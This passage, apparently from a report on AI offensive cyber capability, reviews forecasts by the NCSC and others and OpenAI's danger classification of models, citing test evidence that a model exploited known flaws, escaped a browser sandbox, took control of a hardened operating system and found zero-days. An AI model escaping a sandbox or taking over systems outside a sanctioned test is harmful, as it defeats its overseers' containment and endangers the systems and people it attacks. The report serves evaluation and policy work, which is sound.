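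The sceptics Childs and Garrity accurately described the data available in July, and Garrity said that exploitation might catch up later. But anyone who treated their conclusions as a forecast for the rest of the year would have been badly surprised in the autumn.

One forecast is still open. In NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

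AI companies base their safety thresholds on direct tests rather than bounty rankings or vulnerability credits. OpenAI sorts models by how dangerous their hacking abilities could be. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company released the first model it treated as "High" in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack and six months before the first known ARTEX attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a classification that required further safeguards before release. SecurityWeek reports that the evidence included a perfect score at turning known flaws into exploits, an escape from a browser's sandbox and full control of a hardened operating system. It also included two zero-days that the model found by itself in a controlled test rather than a bounty programme.

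The NCSC's newest forecast is also based on a test. The agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in response to the Zero Energy results, and it expects open models to reach similar ability during 2027. This forecast is more useful than a warning based on CVE totals because it specifies an ability and a year, and the institute can check it by running open models on the same network.
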